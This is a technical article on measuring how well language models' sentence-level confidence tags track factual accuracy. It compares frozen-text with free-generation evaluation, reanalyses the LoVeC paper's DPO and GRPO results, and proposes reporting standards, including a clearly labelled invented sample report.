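| Gemma | PopQA | 0.371 → 0.504 | 0.642 → 0.635 | 0.653 → 0.666 |

DPO ranks the sentences better than GRPO in five of the six rows on frozen text, but GRPO does better in five of the six in free generation. Calibration can change in the opposite direction. For Llama on WildHallu, GRPO has a lower ECE-M than DPO on frozen text (0.025 vs. 0.050) but a higher one in free generation (0.082 vs. 0.054). The largest change is in Gemma's SFT version, which is far behind the other two on frozen WildHallu text but slightly ahead of them in free generation.

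Other comparisons came out in the same order on frozen text and in free generation. Zhang and colleagues tried logarithmic, quadratic and linear rewards for GRPO on Llama, and the logarithmic reward was best and the linear one worst on all three scores. DPO training with GPT-4o's labels also beat DPO training with Llama's own labels on every score. However, the sizes of the gaps differed between the two settings. The difference in ECE-M between the logarithmic and linear rewards, for example, was 0.083 on frozen text and 0.022 in free generation.

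### Chance, training and text

Some of the reversals are probably noise. If the nearly 5,000 WildHallu sentences carry as much information as 2,500 independent ones, a Spearman correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two versions that rate different texts has one of about 0.020. In free generation, Llama's DPO version trails GRPO by only 0.010, so the two are effectively tied. DPO's lead of 0.034 on frozen text is more likely to be real, because both versions rated the same sentences. The jump of 0.211 for Gemma's SFT version is far too large to be chance.

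GRPO improved relative to DPO in five of the six rows when the evaluation moved from frozen to free text. In six fair coin flips, at least five would match about 22% of the time, and these rows aren't independent, since they come from only two pairs of trained models.

If GRPO's gain is real, the training data may explain it. Each DPO pair contained the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's ratings as tags and once with random wrong tags. This resembles the frozen test, where only the tags on the base model's sentences vary. In GRPO training, the model instead wrote new answers and was rewarded for the sentences and tags together, which is closer to free generation. This explanation fits the Spearman scores for Llama on WildHallu but not the ECE-M scores, where GRPO did better on frozen text and worse in free generation. Nor does it explain why Gemma did much better on its own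 text after SFT, which used the base model's sentences with the right tags.

A language model calculates the probabilities for its next word from the text so far, with no separate memory of having written that text. Both LoVeC tests use the same tag format and take the model's most probable output. If an evaluator fed a model's free answer back to it through iterative tagging, the model should therefore give the same tags, apart from small numerical differences. Writing a sentence doesn't in itself improve the tag, so the differences between the two settings must come mainly from the texts.

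Average length and accuracy barely changed, at least for Llama on WildHallu. The trained versions' answers averaged 131 to 134 words, about the same as the original model's, and their factuality was 0.01 or 0.02 higher. But averages can hide differences that matter for ranking. A text whose sentences all rate 7 out of 10 has the same average as one in which 70% of sentences rate 10 and the rest rate 0, but only the second gives a tagger anything to rank. The averages also don't cover Gemma, where the largest change occurred.

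The difference in texts also affects the comparison with LUQ, the sampling method. Zhang and colleagues list the same scores for LUQ in both settings, which suggests that LUQ rated the base model's text both times. On frozen WildHallu text, the Spearman correlation of the GRPO-trained Llama is 0.002 higher than LUQ's. In the free-generation results, it is 0.063 higher, but the two methods rate different sentences.

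The two settings are easy to mix up. Zhang and colleagues also averaged LUQ's scores with the DPO version's tags, and they describe this as a test on frozen text. However, the DPO scores they use as the baseline come from frozen text for Gemma and from free generation for Llama. On WildHallu, the combination improves Llama's Spearman correlation by 0.022 over the free-generation baseline, but by 0.039 over the DPO version's score on frozen text.

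### What a model can do when in doubt

A frozen text also prevents a model from leaving out claims in which it has low confidence. Suppose two models could each make the same 100 claims about a subject. Both have high confidence in the same 80, which are true, and low confidence in the other 20, half of which are true. On a frozen text with all 100 claims, the two models give the same tags and get the same score. In free generation, one model writes all 100 claims and tags the 20 low-confidence ones 0.5, so its reader gets ten false claims with low tags. The other model writes only the 80 true claims, so its reader gets no false ones.

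An evaluator can simulate part of this on fixed text by deleting every statement tagged below some threshold. In the Stiff Person Syndrome example, deleting the statements tagged below 0.5 removes both false ones and keeps the four true ones. The simulation can't show whether the model would have left those statements out on its own, or what it would have written instead.

Training can encourage a model to avoid doubtful claims. In the GRPO reward code that Zhang and colleagues published, a true sentence tagged 10 gets 33.1 points and a false one tagged 0 gets 31.6. A sentence that is equally likely to be completely true or completely false gets at most 27.7 on average, when tagged 5. The model therefore gets a lower average reward for a sentence it can't judge than for a false one it marks as false.

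In LoVeC this incentive had little effect on average accuracy. Confidence training had a much larger effect on content in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026). Its version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first writes out reasoning about a question, including which points are uncertain, and then lists its claims with a confidence score for each. One training stage used DPO pairs with the same claims but different reasoning about confidence and different scores, so the pairs never favoured one claim over another. The accuracy of the model's claims still rose after this stage, from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench, a set of user questions, and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies.

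The method can also drop claims below a confidence threshold before it writes the final answer. The gain may have come from different claims or from better filtering, and frozen text would have excluded both. LoVeC's models add a confidence tag to a sentence after writing it, while Liu and Wang's model considers its uncertainty first. This difference may explain why LoVeC's DPO training, which also used pairs with identical content, hardly changed accuracy.

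A model can also keep a doubtful claim but make it less specific. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had five models revise their own answers this way. Each model split its answer into claims and gave each one a confidence score. For every claim below a threshold, it wrote a series of vaguer versions and kept the most specific one that scored above the threshold.

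Goren and colleagues measured how much detail survives by estimating how many people or things each claim could describe. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 20,000 people born in London and 135,000 born in England, out of 12 million people. On a scale of detail from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. They compared error rates across different amounts of retained detail. On biographies, vaguer wording led to 21% fewer errors on average than deletion, and on questions from 38 subjects it led to 13% fewer.

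The benefit on biographies was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Qwen3-4B, so models can differ in how well they use their confidence as well as in how well they state it. When models were told to match their level of detail to their certainty while writing, their error rates on biographies were about 12 percentage points higher than when they revised afterward, for the same amount of detail.

A model that writes freely can also hedge. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to tag each sentence as it writes. Another model then rewrites the answer with expressions of doubt that match the tags. A hedge changes the statement itself. If someone was born in 1867, "She was born in 1868" is false, but "She was probably born in 1868" is harder to label. A model tagging a frozen text cannot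 add the "probably", but when the text is freely generated, the evaluator has to decide how to score such hedges.

### Does confidence affect whether models answer?

Much of the evidence that models act on their confidence comes from abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an experiment with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, was the best predictor of when it would abstain.

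The researchers then changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence. Its abstention rate was 66.5% at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. This is strong evidence that the activations control abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers chose which activations to change by comparing questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the intervention may have directly made abstaining less attractive. A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of that shift also includes the confidence in abstaining.

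A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the answer's truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models to answer questions and rate their confidence on a scale of ten labelled levels. The models later chose whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In all eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. Confidence calculated from answer probabilities showed no such consistent difference. Two taggers with the same AUROC on frozen text could therefore differ in what they withhold from users.

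Telling a model how cautious to be may not work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model with prompts that told it to answer only above a certain level of confidence. Its refusal rate barely changed with the level. Having the model state its confidence and then applying a fixed cut-off worked better. In long solutions to mathematics problems, they highlight doubtful steps rather than delete them, because later steps often depend on them. An evaluator can also apply a fixed cut-off to frozen text, but can't use that text to observe a model's own decision to refuse.

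### Revising after a low tag

Low confidence may also lead a model to check its work. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that models trained on confidence labels wrote longer answers and checked them more when their confidence was low. At the lowest confidence level, their answers were nearly five times as long as the original model's. But long, difficult reasoning could instead cause low confidence.

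In free-form tagging, each tag is already part of the text when the model writes its next sentence. After giving a 4 to the claim that a lack of dopamine causes Stiff Person Syndrome, a model might correct itself or avoid building on the claim. An evaluator can test this by stopping the model after its first tag, changing the tag to 2 or 9, and letting the model continue. If the later sentences differ in accuracy or detail, the tags are influencing the text. On frozen text, an early tag can influence only the later tags.

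### Confidence given with an answer or afterwards

A model may also report a different level of confidence when asked about its answer later. Meyer and colleagues compared the confidence two models reported when they answered trivia questions with the P(True) they gave the same answers in a separate request.

| Model | Confidence | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | With the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
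| DeepSeek Flash | Afterwards | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Afterwards | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |

DeepSeek's confidence was much too low afterwards, averaging 0.776 although 90.9% of its answers were correct. Tagging every answer 0.909 would have given a Brier score of 0.083, well below DeepSeek's 0.132. Claude's later scores were also less well calibrated, but they ranked its answers better.

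These differences don't isolate the effect of timing, because the question changed too. With each of Meyer and colleagues' two other wordings of the later question, Claude's AUROC was below the 0.937 it got when answering, so whether it ranks its answers better afterwards depends on the wording. The AUROCs are also imprecise, since each model made fewer than ten errors.

Other research suggests that models form their stated confidence by assessing a finished answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations just before its answer had no detectable effect on its stated confidence, while the same changes just after the answer had a substantial effect. According to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after an answer is usually somewhat better calibrated and more predictive than confidence stated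 before it, especially in mathematics. A model given frozen text also assesses a finished answer, so tagging frozen text and tagging freely generated text may have more in common than Meyer and colleagues' results suggest.

Models that reason before they answer are an important exception, because the tag they give with an answer can draw on that reasoning. If a later request omits the reasoning, the model has less information about the same answer.

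### Why free generation is not enough

Free generation includes all these effects but can't separate them. In the example with 100 possible claims, a model that writes only the 80 it gets right with full confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0. A model that writes all 100 correctly with full confidence gets the same score, as does one that writes a single obvious sentence.

Wu and colleagues had models tag each step of their own solutions to 100 very hard mathematics problems, and the results show how misleading the scores can be. The last column gives the Brier score from giving every step the same tag, equal to the share of correct steps.

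| Model | Correct steps | AUROC | Brier | Brier of a constant tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

Gemini's Brier score is less than half of Qwen's, but neither model did better than a constant tag. Nearly all of the gap between the two models comes from the accuracy of the solutions. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the larger models' better calibration scores to accuracy.

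The same problem can affect training. Liu and Wang tried a GRPO reward that combined claim correctness with a Brier score for confidence. The sampled answers made different claims, so their rewards differed mostly because of which claims were correct. About 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Even when they used GRPO for calibration alone, AUROC on FactBench was only 0.602, compared with 0.648 for DPO on pairs with identical claims. Fixed content makes confidence errors easier to measure, and here it also made them easier for the model to learn from.

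### Three tests on the same questions

An evaluator who wants to know how models will perform in normal use can run both tests and add a third that connects them. All three should use the same questions.

1. Every model tags a frozen text by an outside author.
2. Every model writes and tags its own answers.
3. The evaluator removes the tags from those answers, and every model tags all of them again, including its own.

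The third test crosses authors with taggers, and the original tags from the second test provide an extra measurement for each author. Let $F_i$ be the score of model $i$'s original tags on its own text, and let $S_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ when it retags the text by model $j$. The difference between Models A and B in free generation then has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_A-F_B ={}& \underbrace{(F_A-S_{AA})-(F_B-S_{BB})}_{\text{original tags against new ones}} \\
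&+ \underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[(S_{AA}-S_{BA})+(S_{AB}-S_{BB})\bigr]}_{\text{taggers}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[(S_{AA}-S_{AB})+(S_{BA}-S_{BB})\bigr]}_{\text{texts}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the models get these Brier scores.

| Author of the text | Author's original tags | New tags by A | New tags by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In free generation, A leads B by 0.04. Half of that lead comes from A's text, on which both models score 0.02 better than on B's. A also tags each text better than B does, by 0.01. The remaining 0.01 arises because the original tags score better than the new ones by 0.02 for A but only 0.01 for B.

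A model that retags its own text in the original format, with no random sampling and no missing reasoning, should reproduce its original tags. A clear difference points to a mistake in the setup, such as a change in spacing. If the evaluator instead asks for tags in a new conversation with an ordinary request, the comparison shows how much the tags change when someone copies the text elsewhere to have it checked.

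The third test could also explain the large jump for Gemma's SFT version. If the GRPO and DPO versions ranked the SFT version's sentences as well as it does, those sentences would be easier to rank. If only the SFT version ranked them well, it would have an advantage on its own text.

The tags can also help explain what a model leaves out. Suppose B's answer gives a person's birthplace and A's does not. If A gives B's claim a low tag, A may have omitted the birthplace because of low confidence. If A gives it a high tag, A probably omitted it for another reason, such as length. Over many claims, the evaluator can check whether A gives lower tags to the claims it omitted than to those it included.

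A text may be easier because the model that wrote it has more knowledge or because that model gave less information, so an easier text isn't necessarily better. The evaluator should therefore report the number of claims in each model's answers, the share that are true, how often the model refused to answer, and how much detail it gave. Goren and colleagues' measure is one way to quantify detail.

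Most of the extra work is labelling. With three models and 500 claims per text, the three tests require 2,000 truth labels, compared with 500 for the frozen text alone. An evaluator will need fewer labels if they run the second and third tests on only a sample of the questions. If the models will only tag text that somebody else supplies, the first test is enough.

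## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

A reader can't interpret the scores from any of these tests without knowing what text the taggers rated and what each tagger could see. The table lists what a report should state, with one reason for each item.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Author model, its version and its decoding settings | A tagger related to the author may share its phrasing and its mistakes |
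| The frozen text and its truth labels, as files | Others can correct a wrong label and rescore every tagger |
| The unit, and the rule for partly true or unsettled units | The same tags can score better by passage than by sentence |
| Base rate | It determines what a constant tag would score |
| Number of false statements | A large text with few errors gives an imprecise AUROC |
| What each tagger could see | Later sentences can expose an error in an earlier one |
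| Placement in the conversation | Many models give the same text higher confidence in the assistant's turn |
| Exact prompts | A small change of wording can move the tags |
| Scale, and how the evaluator read the score | An average over possible scores breaks ties that the written number leaves |
| Missing tags, and the rule for scoring them | A tagger can gain by refusing to rate hard statements |
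| Baselines, including a constant tag | A score that needs no skill can look good on its own |
| Intervals for the differences between taggers | A small lead may be due to chance |
| Each tagger's version, reasoning setting and test dates | Providers update and withdraw models |
| For trained taggers, the source of the training labels and the number of runs | One run can't show how much the result varies between runs |

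Stated confidence depends more on the wording of the request for confidence than on the wording of the request for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* gives robustness scores for stated confidence, where 1 means that rewording changes nothing. The average was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. A report that prints the answer prompt but only describes the confidence prompt therefore leaves out the more influential wording.

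Some models give fairly stable confidence scores when the request is reworded. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 questions with two wordings of the confidence request, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation stays the same if one wording raises every score by the same amount, and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without making it more informative.

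Including the prompt in the report lets readers check whether it defines the middle of the confidence scale. One instruction in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) defines only the endpoints, 0 and 20, so a score of 14 has no stated meaning.

A model's name may not be enough to identify the tagger. "Llama 3.1 8B", for example, could refer to any of three setups that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions. They used the probabilities of the answer options as the model's confidence. ECE was 0.066 for the base model, 0.118 for the version trained to follow instructions, and 0.167 for that version in the usual chat format.

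Every score needs its own interval or test. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers between the user's and the assistant's turn, they compared Brier scores with a paired rank test. ECE has no value for a single answer, so they used a paired bootstrap for it. All 18 differences in Brier score were significant at the 1% level, but only 15 of the 18 differences in ECE were.

### A sample report

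The following methods paragraph and results table show how little space most of this takes. Every detail and number in them is invented.

> Model X (version of 3 March 2026, temperature 0) wrote 200 encyclopaedic passages, which a program split into 1,200 sentences. Model Y checked each sentence against web pages saved on 5 April 2026. One wrong detail made a sentence false. Before tagging began, two people checked every "false" label and 200 of the "true" ones. The evidence settled 1,140 sentences, and the scores leave out the other 60. Of the 1,140, 912 (80%) were true and 228 were false, with the false ones coming from 121 passages. Taggers A and B (versions of 10 February and 22 March 2026) rated the text from 12 to 14 April with reasoning off. For each sentence, they received the question, the full passage and the sentence in the user's turn of a new conversation, without the author's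 name. The prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 20 and defined 14 as a 70% chance that the whole sentence is true. Each tagger answered three wordings, printed in the appendix, and the table averages their scores. The analysis uses the written number. A tag still missing after one repeated request counts as 0.5. The constant tagger gives each sentence the base rate of the other passages. Recalibration uses Platt scaling, fitted on one half of the passages and applied to the other. Intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole passages. The text, labels and tags are available for download.

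| Invented results | Brier | Brier after recalibration | ECE | AUROC | Share with most common tag | Missing tags (of 3,420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tag | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| Tagger A | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 31% | 0 |
| Tagger B | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 58% | 7 |
| A − B | −0.024 | −0.003 | −0.08 | 0.01 | | |
| 95% interval | −0.033 to −0.015 | −0.010 to 0.004 | −0.10 to −0.06 | −0.02 to 0.04 | | |

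Tagger B ranks the sentences about as well as Tagger A and loses points mostly because its confidence is poorly calibrated. The other columns show this, but a reader with only the first would conclude that B is barely better than a constant. Either tagger could work for choosing which sentences to check first, but A is the safer choice for a fixed threshold unless someone recalibrates B.

### The versions of the LoVeC paper

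Anyone checking a published comparison should first establish which version of the paper they have. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) posted the LoVeC preprint on 29 May as *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation*. The ACL version of July 2026 has a new title. Its abstract no longer names the training methods, and it adds that LoVeC is 20 times faster than methods that sample further answers. The figures below come from the preprint, so anyone citing the ACL version should first check them against its tables.

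The first preprint also has results for ORPO, another method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. On frozen text, the ORPO version of Llama had a lower Spearman correlation than LUQ, the sampling method, on all three question sets (0.450 versus 0.625 on PopQA). Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning improves ranking therefore has to name the training method.

The speed claim comes from free-form tagging. For iterative tagging, Zhang and colleagues included the time the original model took to write the text. That is reasonable for someone who needs both the text and the tags, but a user who already has the text would want the tagging time alone. The figure of 20 therefore doesn't measure how much faster LoVeC rates an existing text, though LoVeC should still be faster than LUQ's repeated sampling.

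### What the LoVeC paper reports

The paper covers much of the list. It gives the full prompts, a link to code, the base models, the evidence for each question set, and the versions of the main training and inference software. All methods used the most probable output. Zhang and colleagues tested both free-form and iterative tagging, and had two people check a sample of the truth labels. The code will be most useful to other evaluators if it includes the frozen sentences and their ratings, since a new run of GPT-4o might label some sentences differently.

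The result tables leave out the number of mostly false sentences and the score a constant tag would get, so a reader can only estimate them. The tables also don't count missing tags, which matters because Zhang and colleagues found that the models often failed to follow the confidence format before training. In iterative tagging, the evaluator supplies the opening marker, which should prevent many such failures, but the untrained models' scores could still depend on how the researchers handled the rest. This problem affects the comparison between the trained models and LUQ less, because the trained models had learned the format and LUQ doesn't require the model to give a number.

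### Checking the tables

Some problems are visible only when a reader compares one table with another.

The Llama and Gemma families each rated text from their own base models. LUQ's Brier score on WildHallu is consistent with this, at 0.145 in the Llama table and 0.119 in the Gemma table, but the difference alone doesn't prove it, because LUQ's score would also change if a different model supplied its further answers. The DPO version's Brier score is 59% lower than LUQ's for Llama and 66% lower for Gemma, but this doesn't show that the training worked better on Gemma, because the two families rated different text. Comparisons within each family are still valid, and in both families the DPO version has a lower Brier score than LUQ on all three question sets.

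The test of LUQ combined with the DPO version should use frozen text, but its Llama baseline, unlike its Gemma baseline, comes from free generation. The table below adds Llama's DPO scores from frozen text.

| Llama results | LUQ + DPO | DPO row as printed | DPO on frozen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu, Brier | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Bios, Brier | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| PopQA, Brier | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
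| WildHallu, Spearman | 0.643 | 0.621 | 0.604 |
| Bios, Spearman | 0.725 | 0.674 | 0.656 |
| PopQA, Spearman | 0.703 | 0.626 | 0.631 |

If the combined scores come from frozen text, using the correct baseline reduces the improvement in Brier score on PopQA from 0.009 to 0.002. The combined scores still rank sentences better on all three question sets.

One of the combined scores can't be right if the method simply averages the two confidence scores for each sentence. For scores $a$ and $b$ and a label $y$,

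$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 \le \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}.$$

The Brier score of the average therefore can't exceed the average of the two Brier scores. For Llama on WildHallu, that limit is $(0.145+0.060)/2 = 0.103$, or 0.104 with the free-form score, but the table gives 0.119. LUQ's Brier score for Gemma on the same questions is also 0.119, so this may be a copying error. The number is not reliable evidence of how much the combination worsens the Brier score. The other five combined Brier scores, two for Llama and three for Gemma, are within their limits.

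**Passage and sentence scores.** In the preprint's section on passage-level results, Llama's free-form table has "sentence-level" in its caption. Readers can check which unit a table uses by looking at LUQ's row. On Llama's WildHallu text, LUQ's Brier score is 0.145 by sentence and 0.080 by passage. A table that puts 0.145 for LUQ next to passage-level scores for LoVeC exaggerates LoVeC's advantage. On frozen text, for example, the GRPO version of LoVeC has a passage-level score of 0.033, so LUQ's score is 2.4 times as high with the right unit and 4.4 times as high with the wrong one. Such a mix-up would change the size of the advantage but not its direction, and it would not affect the sentence-level results.

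The first preprint reports that the DPO and GRPO versions outperform every baseline on every measure, for both families. This holds for most of the Gemma table, but on frozen PopQA text the GRPO version has a worse ECE-M than LUQ (0.181 compared with 0.151). Its Brier score and Spearman correlation are slightly better than LUQ's, and the DPO version is ahead of LUQ on all three measures.

The lack of intervals matters most for the ranking scores. The GRPO version of Llama leads LUQ in Spearman correlation by less than 0.01 on every question set, so the results don't establish that it ranks sentences better. On Bios, with only 183 answers, even the DPO version's lead of 0.018 could be due to chance. The differences in Brier score are much larger, from 0.054 to 0.115, and are unlikely to be due to chance.

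Intervals calculated from the test sentences would apply only to these particular models. A DPO run with a different random seed might score differently. To make a claim about DPO as a training method, an evaluator should train several versions and report how much their scores vary.

### Claims a frozen-text result can support

A frozen-text result can support the claim that one tagger scored better than another on a particular text with a particular procedure. It can also support a claim about similar texts if the passages are a fair sample of them. If the tags have been shown to be linked to correctness, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* recommends using them to rank answers, not as calibrated probabilities.

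The table gives examples of overstated claims, with a corrected version of each. Taggers A and B are from the invented sample.

| Overreaching claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|
| "DPO training gives better confidence scores than LUQ." | "On WildHallu answers written by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one DPO-trained version had a Brier score of 0.060 and LUQ had 0.145." |
| "Gemma judges facts better than Llama after DPO training." | "The DPO versions of Gemma and Llama each had a lower Brier score than LUQ on their own base model's text. The two families rated different texts." |
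| "GRPO ranks sentences better than LUQ." | "The GRPO version of Llama and LUQ had nearly equal Spearman correlations, and the results don't show which ranks better." |
| "Tagger A is better at recognising what it doesn't know." | "Tagger A had the better Brier score on this text. The test did not separate factual knowledge from judgment about confidence." |
| "Taggers A and B rank sentences equally well." | "The difference in AUROC was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04." |
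| "When Tagger A is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time." | "Tagger A had an ECE of 0.06 on a text that was 80% true. Its calibration may differ on other texts." |
| "Tagger A will warn readers about errors in its own answers." | "Tagger A gave lower tags to many of Model X's errors. A test on its own answers would show whether it does the same there." |
| "Confidence training reduced hallucinations." | "Confidence training improved the tags on a text that stayed the same. The frozen-text test did not measure what the model writes." |
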